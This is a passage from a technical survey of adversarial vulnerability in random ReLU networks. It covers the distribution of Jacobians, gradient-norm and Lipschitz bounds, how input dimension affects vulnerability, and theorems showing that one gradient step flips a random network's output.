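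The Gaussian shape comes from the central limit theorem, since every entry is a sum over the many units of a wide layer. The entries of $J(x)$ and $a(x)$ are also independent, even though they all depend on the same masks. The random signs of the weights and biases make the covariance between any two entries zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The proof applies this argument layer by layer. It relies on the limit of infinite width, because at finite width the entries are uncorrelated but not fully independent.

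### Why the distribution does not depend on the input

The Jacobian $J(x)$ depends on $x$, but its distribution over random networks does not. A simple example is the network $f(x) = p \, \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, which has one input and one hidden unit, with $p$ and $w$ drawn as independent Gaussians with mean zero. Its derivative is $pw$ if $wx > 0$ and zero if $wx < 0$, so in any one network exactly one of the derivatives at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ is zero. Across many random networks, the two derivatives have the same distribution, because each is zero half the time and otherwise distributed as the product of two independent Gaussians with mean zero.

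Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general version that does not need wide layers. It applies if the weights and biases come from distributions that are symmetric about zero and give no single value a positive probability. With the layers below a unit fixed, flipping the signs of its incoming weights and bias together switches it between active and inactive. Both signs are equally likely, so the masks behave like fair coin tosses, independent of each other and of the sizes of the weights. Replacing the real masks with random ones therefore changes the Jacobian's distribution only by random sign flips of its rows. These flips do not affect lengths or singular values, and in the network of Kumano and colleagues the random signs in $P_{\text{out}}$ absorb them. The distribution of $J(x)$ is thus the same for every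 input at any width. Only the Gaussian shape and the independence of the entries require large width.

### The tests

Kumano and colleagues drew 10,000 networks with 1,000 inputs, one output and width 5,000, and computed one entry of $J(x)$ in each. The histogram of these entries matched the predicted Gaussian at depths of 10 and 100, for two different random inputs, and for both plain and residual networks. The offset also matched its predicted distribution. In the plain network of depth 10, the correlation was $-0.01$ between two different entries of the Jacobian and 0.00 between an entry and the offset. With 10,000 samples, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.01. These results are consistent with independence, though zero correlation does not establish it.

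The theory failed at width 10, where the histogram had a far taller peak near zero than the Gaussian, so most networks had a smaller derivative than predicted. The fit improved at width 100, and Kumano and colleagues judge that their theorems hold well at widths above roughly 1,000. They did not test the distribution in trained networks, whose weights no longer come from one known distribution. Training can also change the Jacobian a great deal.

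### Jacobians at two inputs of the same network

Two inputs can have identically distributed Jacobians that are still related, because the same weights produce both. Kumano and colleagues measured the relation in plain networks of depth 10 by comparing values at $x$ with values at a second input:

| Second input | Correlation of a Jacobian entry | Correlation of the offset |
|---|---|---|
| $0.999x$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
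| $0.99x$ | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| $0.5x$ | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Another random input | 0.03 | 0.42 |

They offer no theory for these numbers, but a rough calculation for wide networks explains the 0.03. A path through the network counts towards both Jacobians only if all its units are active at both inputs. The correlation is therefore a product over layers, and the factor for each layer is the chance that a unit active at one input is also active at the other. If an angle $\theta_\ell$ separates the two vectors entering layer $\ell$, and the biases are negligible, that chance is $1 - \theta_\ell/\pi$. Each ReLU layer then brings the vectors closer together:

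$$\cos\theta_{\ell+1} = \frac{\sin\theta_\ell + (\pi - \theta_\ell)\cos\theta_\ell}{\pi} .$$

Two random inputs centred on zero are almost perpendicular in 1,000 dimensions, so a first-layer unit that is active for one input has a 0.5 chance of being active for the other. This chance rises to 0.60 in the second layer and 0.83 in the tenth. The product over all ten layers is 0.034, close to the measured value. The offsets at the two inputs stay more alike than the Jacobians because the biases of later layers pass through fewer masks, and those masks are more similar for the two inputs.

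The figures for rescaled inputs are harder to explain. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number changes no mask, so the correlation would be exactly 1. Biases allow some units to switch, but for a 1% change of scale the same kind of calculation puts the share that switch below 0.2% of each layer, whatever the size of the biases. That would give a correlation of about 0.98 at $0.99x$, not 0.91.

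The Jacobians at unrelated inputs have such a low correlation that an attack direction computed at one input is nearly useless at the other, at least in a random network of this depth. Each further layer multiplies the correlation by another factor below 1, so it is even lower in deeper networks. The single perturbation that changed the labels of 60% of photographs for VGG-19 must therefore have relied on something in the trained weights or on the similarity of real photographs to one another.

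### How much one network differs from the average

The variance $\omega^L/d$ is an average over networks, and in a narrow or very deep network the average can be misleading. Hanin and Nica studied what happens to the length of a fixed unit vector $u$ when the Jacobian multiplies it. They set $\omega = 1$ and let the layers have widths $n_1, \ldots, n_L$. Let $S$ be the squared length of $Ju$, scaled so that its average over networks is 1. Then $S$ is approximately log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is approximately Gaussian:

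$$\ln S \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}, \, \beta\right), \qquad \beta \approx 5 \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{n_\ell} .$$

The number 5 comes from the variance of a single unit's contribution to the squared length. Let $z$ be the unit's entry before the mask, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s$. After the mask, the unit contributes $z^2$ half the time and nothing otherwise. This contribution has mean $s/2$ and mean square $3s^2/2$, so its variance is $5s^2/4$, which is 5 times the square of its mean. Averaging over $n$ units divides this ratio by $n$, so each layer multiplies the squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance of about $5/n$. Over many layers, the sum of the logarithms of these factors is approximately Gaussian. Its mean must be $-\beta/2$ for the average of $S$ to stay at 1.

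For equal widths, $\beta$ is 5 times the depth divided by the width:

| Depth | Width | $\beta$ | Median of $S$ | Middle 95% of networks | Networks above the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.82 to 1.21 | 48% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.51 to 1.8 | 44% |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.001 to 6.6 | 13% |

At depth 10 and width 5,000, the squared length in a typical network is close to the average. At depth 100 and width 100, the median squared length is only 8% of the average. About 13% of the networks exceed the average, and they contribute 87% of it. Most such networks therefore have gradients much smaller than $\omega^L/d$ suggests, and a few have much larger ones.

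The behavior of $S$ also depends on whether the width or the depth grows. If the depth stays fixed while the width grows, $S$ tends to 1 and the fluctuations disappear. But $\ln S$ drifts away from zero in proportion to the depth when the width is fixed, so $S$ can still fluctuate a great deal in a wide network if it is deep enough. The theorem of Kumano and colleagues applies to growing width at fixed depth.

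### Gaussian entries and a log-normal length

It may seem odd that the entries are Gaussian while the length is log-normal. The two results fit together once one separates the hidden layers from the input matrix. Take a network with one output. Working backwards from the output, the weights and masks turn $P_{\text{out}}$ into a vector of $N$ numbers, and $P_{\text{in}}$ then combines these numbers into the $d$ entries of the Jacobian. Since the masks act like independent coin tosses, each entry is

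$$J_j = \sqrt{\frac{S}{d}} \; g_j ,$$

where the $g_j$ are independent standard Gaussians. Here $S$ is the squared length of the backward vector, scaled to average 1, and it is roughly log-normal with nearly the same $\beta$. If the width grows while the depth stays fixed, $S$ settles at 1 and only the Gaussian is left, as Theorem 4.1 says.

At finite width, all the entries in the row share one value of $S$, so they are large together in some networks and small together in others. They are still uncorrelated, because the $g_j$ have independent signs, so a correlation test cannot detect this dependence. It can be detected from the fourth moment, which divided by the squared variance is 3 for a Gaussian and $3e^{\beta}$ here (3.03 at $\beta = 0.01$ and about 445 at $\beta = 5$).

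The same formula explains why the test failed at width 10. With depth 10, $\beta$ is again 5, although the log-normal approximation is less accurate for such narrow layers. In the median network, the entries are less than a third of their predicted size, so their distribution has a tall peak near zero. In about 1% of these networks, some layer has no active units, so the Jacobian is exactly zero.

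### The singular values

The log-normal law applies to a direction $u$ chosen before the weights are drawn. It describes random noise well, but an attacker who sees the matrix can choose a direction that the matrix stretches far more than average. The attacker's advantage depends on how unequal the singular values are.

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, calculated the distribution of the Jacobian's singular values for a network with $L$ layers, where the input, the output and every layer have width $N$, as $N$ goes to infinity. They used free probability, a theory of large random matrices that assigns each matrix a function called the S-transform. The S-transform of a product of suitably independent matrices is the product of their S-transforms. The Jacobian is a product of masks and weight matrices, so its S-transform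 follows from those of a single mask and a single weight matrix. Expanding the result gives the mean squared singular value, $(\sigma_w^2/2)^L$, which is $\omega^L$ again.

At $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ this mean is 1 at every depth, but the variance of the squared singular values grows with depth. For Gaussian weights it is $2L$, half from the masks and half from the weights. Orthogonal weight matrices stretch every direction equally, which removes the weights' half and leaves a variance of $L$. They would remove all the variance in a network without activations, but each ReLU mask deletes about half the directions in its layer regardless of the weights.

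At depth 10 with Gaussian weights, the Jacobian's squared singular values have mean 1 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. None can be negative, and roughly half are zero because the Jacobian's rank cannot exceed the number of active units in any layer, so the network must stretch a few directions much more than average. Dadoun and colleagues quote an earlier result that the operator norm, which is the largest singular value, grows as $L(\sigma_w^2/2)^L$. This rate fits the square of the norm instead, because doubling every weight multiplies the norm by $2^L$ and the quoted rate by $4^L$. At $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the norm therefore grows roughly as the square root of the depth.

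This spectrum shows that Theorem 4.1 doesn't extend to a Jacobian whose size grows with the width. If all the entries of an $N \times N$ matrix were independent Gaussians with variance $1/N$, its squared singular values would have a variance of 1, and almost surely none would be zero. For the square Jacobian at depth 10, the squared singular values have a variance of 20 and half of them are zero, so the entries can't all be independent. The theorem is still correct because it applies when the numbers of inputs and outputs stay fixed as the width grows. Any small block of the Jacobian then looks like independent Gaussians, and the dependence shows only in blocks whose size is comparable to the width. For an image classifier with many pixels and ten classes, the hidden layers therefore have to be wide compared with the number of pixels before the whole matrix can safely be treated as Gaussian.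 The condition is weaker if only a few rows matter, since treating a single row as Gaussian requires only a steady value of $S$.

### Weights that are not Gaussian

Software does not always draw weights from a Gaussian, so it matters how far the results depend on that choice. For the length of $Ju$ they hardly do. Hanin and Nica allow any symmetric distribution with finite moments and no single value of positive probability. Beyond the mean and variance, only the fourth moment appears in $\beta$, in one extra term from the first layer:

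$$\frac{2(\mu_4 - 3)}{n_1} \sum_j u_j^4 ,$$

where $\mu_4$ is the fourth moment of the weights after scaling to variance 1. It is 3 for a Gaussian, so the term vanishes, and 1.8 for a uniform distribution. Even if $u$ changes only one pixel, which makes the sum as large as possible, uniform weights lower $\beta$ by less than 5% in a network with ten equal layers. If $u$ spreads over a thousand pixels, the effect is negligible.

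Dadoun and colleagues prove a similar result for the operator norm. They fix the depth $L$, take square weight matrices with independent entries of mean zero and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the width, and require that no single entry be too large. As $n$ grows, the ratio of the Jacobian's norm to its norm with Gaussian weights tends to 1. To prove this, they replace one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and compare $\|UXV\|$ with $\|UGV\|$, where $X$ is the original layer, $G$ is its Gaussian replacement, and $U$ and $V$ are the products of the factors on either side. Recent results on random matrices show that the two norms are close, and adding up the $L$ small differences gives the theorem.

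The theorem also covers pruning, which removes a fraction $s$ of a network's weights to save computation. Removing weights at random lowers the variance, which multiplies the operator norm by $(1 - s)^{L/2}$. Removing half the weights of a 10-layer network cuts the norm to about 3% of its original value. Multiplying the remaining weights by $1/\sqrt{1 - s}$ restores the norm, as long as the network does not become too sparse. In simulations at width 256, this correction stopped working when 99% of the weights were gone.

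The right correction depends on which weights are removed. Removing the smallest half of a set of Gaussian weights lowers their mean square by only 7%, so scaling up the remaining weights by about 4% is enough. Removing a random half requires scaling them up by 41%. Using the 41% correction after removing the smallest weights would inflate the norm about 22-fold over 10 layers.

Dadoun and colleagues prove that the norm keeps the same limit even if the Gaussian weights are slightly correlated, as long as the correlation between any two weights in a layer is much smaller than $n^{-3/2}/\log n$, which is about 0.00004 at width $n = 256$. This result is less well supported, because it assumes that the masks are independent of the weights. The sign-flipping argument guarantees this for independent symmetric weights but not for correlated ones. In their experiments, the assumption looked sound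 when the correlation between weights was about 0.01 and clearly failed when it was about 0.45.

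## How much more does a perturbation do when it follows the Jacobian?

Inside a linear region, a perturbation $\delta$ changes an output by $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is that output's row of $J(x)$. In a wide random network, the $d$ entries of $g$ are independent Gaussians with variance $\omega^L/d$, which makes it easy to compare a perturbation chosen independently of $g$ with one aligned with it.

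### Random and aligned perturbations

Suppose an attacker moves each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$, choosing each sign $s_i$ by a fair coin toss. The output changes by $\varepsilon \sum_i s_i g_i$, and the positive and negative terms largely cancel. The sum has $d$ independent terms of variance $\omega^L/d$, so its standard deviation is $\omega^{L/2}$ and the output typically moves by about $\varepsilon\omega^{L/2}$.

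If the attacker chooses $s_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ instead, every term becomes $|g_i|$ and nothing cancels. A Gaussian's mean absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the output moves by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| \approx \varepsilon d \sqrt{\frac{2\omega^L}{\pi d}} = \varepsilon\,\omega^{L/2}\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}} .$$

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d = 3{,}072$ and the last factor is about 44. Both perturbations change each pixel by the same amount. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) distinguish adversarial noise by the way the effects of its coordinates add up when they would otherwise cancel.

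Under an $\ell_2$ budget the gap is slightly larger. A random direction of length $\varepsilon$ has a component of only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ along $g$, while the aligned perturbation puts its whole length there. An $\ell_1$ budget gives the attacker much less to gain, because the best pixel is only a few times more influential than a random one. In units of $\varepsilon\omega^{L/2}$, the output changes at $d = 3{,}072$ are:

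| Budget | Random perturbation | Aligned perturbation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.018 | 1 | 55 |
| $\ell_1$, one pixel | 0.018 | 0.07 | just under 4 |

The ratios do not depend on the depth or the gain, since $\omega^{L/2}$ multiplies both columns. They also hold in narrow networks, where all the entries of $g$ share a random scale that cancels in the same way.

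At this size, a random sign pattern has less than a $10^{-100}$ chance of achieving even half the aligned effect. But an attacker does not need to know $g$ well. A perturbation with 60% of the signs right, and the errors spread evenly over large and small entries, produces 20% of the aligned effect, which is about nine times the effect of noise.

A theory that treats the perturbation as independent of the weights underestimates the effect of the attack. Averaging over the weights with $\delta$ held fixed gives a mean squared output change of $\omega^L \|\delta\|_2^2/d$, which depends on $\delta$ only through its length. The coin-toss pattern and the sign of $g$ both have length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the formula predicts the same change for both. This prediction is right for the noise but 44 times too small for the attack.

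### How much noise a ReLU network tolerates

The Gaussian calculation assumes random weights and applies only within one region. *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data* (Kůrková, 2026) bounds the effect of noise for any weights. It considers a network with two classes and $n$ units, including the output unit. The network assigns a single class to each convex cell of the input space, and each unit contributes at most one flat wall to a given cell. Each cell therefore has at most $n$ walls, regardless of the number of cells.

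Let $a$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest wall, and draw the noise $\xi$ uniformly from all vectors of length $r$. A wall at distance $a$ cuts a cap off the sphere of possible noisy inputs, and the cap holds at most a fraction $e^{-a^2 d/(2r^2)}$ of the sphere's surface. Adding up the caps for $n$ walls gives

$$P\big[\text{same answer at } x + \xi\big] \;\ge\; 1 - n\, e^{-a^2 d/(2r^2)} .$$

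The caps are small because noise of length $r$ in $d$ dimensions has a component of only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ in any one direction, which is also why noise barely moves the output of a random network. With 3,072 inputs and 10,000 units, noise 9.7 times as long as the distance $a$ to the nearest wall leaves the answer unchanged at least 99.9% of the time. A perturbation aimed straight at that wall reaches it with a length of only $a$.

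Kůrková concludes that robustness to noise rises quickly with the input dimension and falls only mildly with the number of units. The claim about units holds if $a$ stays fixed, but extra units add walls, so the nearest wall is typically closer. For a random network with 10,000 first-layer units and no biases, and an image whose pixels have typical size 1, the distance from the image to each first-layer wall is the absolute value of a roughly standard Gaussian. The nearest of the 10,000 walls is therefore typically about 0.0001 away. The 99.9% guarantee then covers noise of length 0.001, while the image has length 55. The network actually tolerates far more noise than this, because crossing most of these walls switches a unit without changing the answer.

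The theorem also bears on a conjecture by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies near virtually every test image. Kůrková supports the improbability, at least for inputs not too close to a wall, but rules out the density, because every input that is not exactly on a wall sits inside a small ball on which the network gives a single answer.

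### Bounds for each pair of norms

A network with $K$ outputs can change in many ways at once, so the largest possible change depends on how one measures it. Kumano and colleagues bound it by

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_q \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\beta_{p,q}\,\omega^{L/2} .$$

They obtain $\beta_{p,q}$ by treating $J(x)$ as a Gaussian matrix, as their Theorem 4.1 allows, and working out its operator norm for large $K$ and $d$. The last two columns below apply the formula to the networks in their main experiment, where $K = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\omega = 1$:

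| Budget $p$ | Output norm $q$ | $\beta_{p,q}$ | Bound at $d = 250$ | Bound at $d = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $K\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | $\sqrt{K/d}$ | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 1 | $\infty$ | $\sqrt{2\ln K/d}$ | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 2 | $1 + \sqrt{K/d}$ | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 2 | $\infty$ | $1$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $\infty$ | $\infty$ | $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$ | 1.26 | 2.52 |

The three missing pairs are those for which computing the operator norm is NP-hard.

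The bound can grow or shrink with the input dimension $d$, depending on the norm that limits the perturbation. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, the attack changes a single pixel, whose influence shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the attack weakens as the image gets larger. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, every pixel can contribute, and the bound grows as $\sqrt{d}$. The output dimension matters most when the output norm adds up changes across outputs. It has no effect on the largest single change under an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ budget.

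The bounds depend on depth only through $\omega^{L/2}$, so they grow or shrink exponentially with depth unless $\omega = 1$. Multiplying the layers' norms would give a looser bound, by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

Kumano and colleagues tested the bounds on networks of width 40,000 and depth 3. For each input dimension, they generated 100 adversarial examples with an automatic version of PGD that directly maximised the output change. The bounds were tight, as they were in similar tests on residual networks and with varying numbers of outputs. However, some samples slightly exceeded the bounds, which cannot happen with a true upper bound.

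They attribute the excess to finite width, and the evidence supports this when both norms are $\ell_2$. In that case the excess shrank as they widened the network, and the theory needed a width above roughly 10,000.

But the bounds can also fail when $K$ and $d$ are finite. The derivation replaces the largest column or row of the matrix with an average one, which is accurate only when both dimensions are very large. With $K = 100$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the longest of the 1,000 columns is about 20% longer than average. The largest $\ell_2$ change under an $\ell_1$ budget therefore exceeds the stated bound by about 20% even in an infinitely wide network.

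The entry for $p = 1$, $q = \infty$ has a more basic problem. It accounts only for the largest of the $K$ entries in one column, but the attacker can also choose any of the $d$ columns. The logarithm should therefore be $\ln(Kd)$ instead of $\ln K$, which raises the bound at $d = 1{,}000$ from 0.010 to 0.015.

As depth increased to 100 layers, the measured changes rose above the bound when both norms were $\ell_2$ and fell below it when both were $\ell_\infty$. Kumano and colleagues suggest that PGD finds good perturbations easily in the $\ell_2$ case but with difficulty in the $\ell_\infty$ case. The spectrum of the Jacobian gives another reason for the rise. If the entries were independent Gaussians, the squared singular values would have a variance of about $K/d$, but the hidden layers add roughly $2LK/N$, where $N$ is the width, so the largest singular value grows with depth even at $\omega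 = 1$. With 100 layers, 100 outputs and a width of 40,000, the added variance is 0.5.

### From one input to all inputs

The proof of these bounds has a gap. The path from $x$ to $x + \delta$ can cross many regions, each with its own Jacobian, so Kumano and colleagues bound the change by $\varepsilon$ times the largest operator norm of $J$ over all inputs. They then calculate the norm at one fixed input and use it in place of the maximum. Even if the norm has a typical value at each input, it could be much larger at some inputs, because a network can have an enormous number of regions.

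The maximum over all inputs is the Lipschitz constant. Two papers on random ReLU networks with one output show how far this constant can exceed the value at a fixed input. Both use first-layer weights that make every Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than in the networks of Kumano and colleagues, so the results below are divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

For a single hidden layer, the two quantities agree under an $\ell_2$ budget. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, prove that the Lipschitz constant lies between two fixed positive numbers with high probability, almost regardless of the width and the input dimension. For deeper networks they prove a similar lower bound, but their upper bound contains the factor

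$$(3\sqrt{2})^L \sqrt{\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}} .$$

At 10 layers, the first part alone is about 1.9 million. That left open whether deep random networks have rare, extremely sensitive inputs or the proof overestimated their sensitivity.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, largely settle the question for networks without biases. To prove their upper bound, they need to consider only inputs of length 1, because scaling an input up or down changes no mask without biases. Few first-layer boundaries pass between two nearby inputs, so the inputs share most of their masks, in later layers too. A fine grid of inputs is therefore enough to control the gradient everywhere.

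Up to constant factors, and with $\omega = 1$, the results are:

| Budget | Gradient's dual norm at one input | Maximum over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\sqrt{d}$ | $\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $1$ | $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\sqrt{\ln d/d}$ | $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ |

For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the fixed-input value is thus correct up to a constant and a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, which grows from 1.4 at 3 layers to only 2.4 at 100. Dirksen and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so this factor is not an artefact of the proof. A very wide random network is therefore about equally sensitive everywhere, and an attacker gains little by searching for an unusually fragile input.

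Under an $\ell_1$ budget the two quantities differ greatly. At a typical input, each pixel has little influence, and even less in larger images. But some inputs have masks that line up so that one pixel's influence is comparable to the length of the whole gradient. The $\ell_1$ rows in the table of $\beta$ values therefore apply to typical inputs, like those in the experiment, but do not bound the change at every input.

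Biases make the result less precise. The lower bounds still hold, but for common bias distributions such as a fixed Gaussian, the upper bounds contain $\sqrt{L} + \sqrt{\ln N}$ in place of $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. The theorem for networks without biases requires a width of at least a constant times $dL^6\ln(eL)$. With 1,000 inputs and 3 layers, this expression without the constant is about 1.5 million, far above the 40,000 units per layer in the experiment.

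### Does vulnerability have to grow with image size?

In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of pixels $d$ if the average weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that under standard initialisation the typical first-layer weight shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the total effect grows as $d/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$. They prove this growth for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at initialisation. Their theorem excludes residual networks, but the Gaussian Jacobian of Kumano and colleagues gives the same growth for them.

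The table of $\beta$ values seems to contradict this because only its last row grows with $d$, but the two results use different budgets. A fixed $\ell_2$ budget allows less change per pixel as the image grows. To keep the change per pixel constant, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale the budget as $\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, which multiplies an $\ell_2$ budget by $\sqrt{d}$ and an $\ell_1$ budget by $d$. When Kumano and colleagues apply this scaling and average over the outputs wherever the norm sums them, every bound grows as $\sqrt{d}$.

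The same distinction explains why this growth is consistent with the finding that high dimension helps against noise. The ratio of the harm from an aligned perturbation to the harm from noise grows as $\sqrt{d}$ whether we fix the $\ell_2$ length or the change per pixel. With the $\ell_2$ length fixed, the ratio grows because noise does less harm as $d$ rises, while the harm from an aligned perturbation stays the same. If the change per pixel is fixed instead, the aligned perturbation does more harm and the effect of noise is constant.

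Rescaling the inputs or the weights does not remove the problem. Kumano and colleagues consider drawing the input weights with variance $1/d^2$ instead of $1/d$, which makes the $\ell_\infty$ bound independent of $d$. But the smaller weights also shrink the network's response to the image by the same factor of $\sqrt{d}$, so the attack is just as large relative to that response. They add that the vanishing signal would make the network untrainable.

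The growth need not persist after training, as a simple construction shows. If we replace each pixel of an image with $k$ identical copies, a network that first averages the copies has $k$ times as many entries in its Jacobian row, each $1/k$ as large. The sum $\sum_i |g_i|$, which determines the effect of an $\ell_\infty$ attack, therefore stays the same. With independent random weights on the copies, it would grow as $\sqrt{k}$.

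Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran almost this experiment. They enlarged the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks of similar structure at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on the size. The networks could have averaged the copied pixels, but ordinary training did not make them do so, and the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Vulnerability grew with it. The number of inputs rises 64-fold from the smallest images to the largest, so this rate implies an eightfold increase in the gradient norm.

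Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence and eventually removed it, at about the training strength where accuracy began to fall. Networks of all four sizes then had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, as if they first reduced the images to their original size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test with about 80,000 photographs that really had 256 pixels per side, in 12 classes, and compared them with reduced copies. Vulnerability depended on dimension much as before, but PGD training achieved a better trade-off at full resolution, because the extra pixels carried information that the network could use, which copied pixels do not. The dependence on dimension therefore does not mean that shrinking images is a good defence.

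## Can one gradient step change a random network's answer?

A perturbation aligned with the Jacobian moves the output much further than noise does. When a network has one output and its answer is the output's sign, whether the perturbation changes the answer also depends on how far the output is from zero and whether the gradient at $x$ still describes the network at the end of the step. For random networks of this kind, a series of theorems since 2020 shows that a very short step, about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, is enough in most cases, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

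### The general argument

Scale the input so that $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$, which gives its pixels a typical size of 1. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* sets the argument out as three lemmas, with constants $a$ and $C$ that do not depend on $d$:

1. The output is not large: $|f(x)| \le a$.
2. The gradient is not small: $\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 \ge C$.
3. The gradient changes by at most $C/3$ anywhere within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$.

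Suppose $f(x) > 0$ and the input moves in a straight line against $\nabla f(x)$. The output initially falls at a rate of at least $C$ per unit of distance, and by the third lemma the rate never drops below $2C/3$. After a distance of $2a/C$, the output has fallen by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so its sign has changed. The step has constant length, while the input has length $\sqrt{d}$.

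In a ReLU network without biases, the first two lemmas reduce to one simple fact. Such a network satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$, and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, show that the gradient points in a uniformly random direction $u$, even though the masks depend on $x$. Therefore

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2} = |u \cdot x| ,$$

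which for large $d$ behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian, with a median of 0.67. The left-hand side is the distance to the decision boundary if the network stays affine on the way there. This predicted distance has the same distribution in shallow and deep networks, in narrow and wide ones, and for any weight variance, as long as the gradient is not zero. Only the third lemma can decide whether the prediction is right.

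For a random linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the prediction is exact, so no shorter step can succeed. The chance that the boundary lies within a small distance $t$ is about $0.8t$, so an attacker limited to a step of length 0.1 can flip only 8% of such functions. The median distance is 0.67, which is 1.2% of the length of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image (55 on this scale) and 0.17% of the length of a 224 by 224 pixel one.

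### Fully connected networks of fixed depth

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first theorem of this kind for the $\ell_2$ norm. They assume Gaussian weights, no biases, a fixed depth, and layers whose width, divided by the previous layer's width, tends to zero as $d$ grows. Under these assumptions, for any fixed nonzero input $x$, gradient flow flips the output's sign within a distance of $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, with probability tending to 1. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so this attack recomputes the gradient continuously.

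Their proof does not use the third lemma. It shows instead that the gradient stays long everywhere near $x$, which is enough for an attack that keeps correcting its direction. A random matrix with many more columns than rows maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of some fixed radius $c$. This remains true when inactive units remove columns, provided a fixed share of the columns is left. The gradient through $t$ such matrices therefore has length at least $c^t$, whichever units are active. The argument needs layers that shrink in width, because a square matrix with half its columns removed cannot reach every output direction.

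Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, replaced the flow with a single step. Their network has one hidden layer of $k$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x),$$

with Gaussian $w_i$ of variance $1/d$ per entry and random signs $a_i$. If $k$ is at least a constant times $d \log^2 d$ and well below $\exp(d^{0.24})$, one step flips the sign with probability $1 - \gamma$, and the required length grows only as $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$.

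With a smooth activation, the gradient changes at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ per unit of distance, up to logarithmic factors, so it barely changes over a step of constant length. A ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches, but few units switch over such a step (about 0.6% for a fixed step of length 1 with $d = 3{,}072$), and their random signs $a_i$ make their effects on the gradient largely cancel.

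The previous argument covers a step chosen in advance, but the attacker's step depends on the weights. The proof therefore lays a fine grid over all possible steps and bounds the gradient change at every grid point simultaneously. Up to $4d$ units can still switch on or off between a grid point and the steps near it, which changes the gradient by about $\sqrt{d/k}$, again up to logarithmic factors. This change is small only if $k$ is much larger than $d$, which is why the width has a lower limit.

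Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks with one to six hidden layers. The smallest multiple $\eta$ of the gradient that flipped the output's sign stayed roughly constant as $d$ and $k$ grew, as the theory predicts. With one hidden layer and both $d$ and $k$ above 50, they flipped every input. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they allowed $\eta$ up to 20. The gradient of this network has length about 0.7, so a step could be as long as 14, about twice the length of a 50-dimensional input.

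The direction $\sum_i a_i w_i$, the unmasked product of the weight matrices, would also work for the ReLU network, although it does not depend on the input. Half the units are active at any input, so this direction makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the true gradient, and an attacker who uses it needs a step about 41% longer. It becomes much less useful in deeper networks, because each further hidden layer divides the cosine of the angle by $\sqrt{2}$. With ten hidden layers, the step would have to be 32 times as long as one along the gradient.

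### Controlling the jumps in many layers

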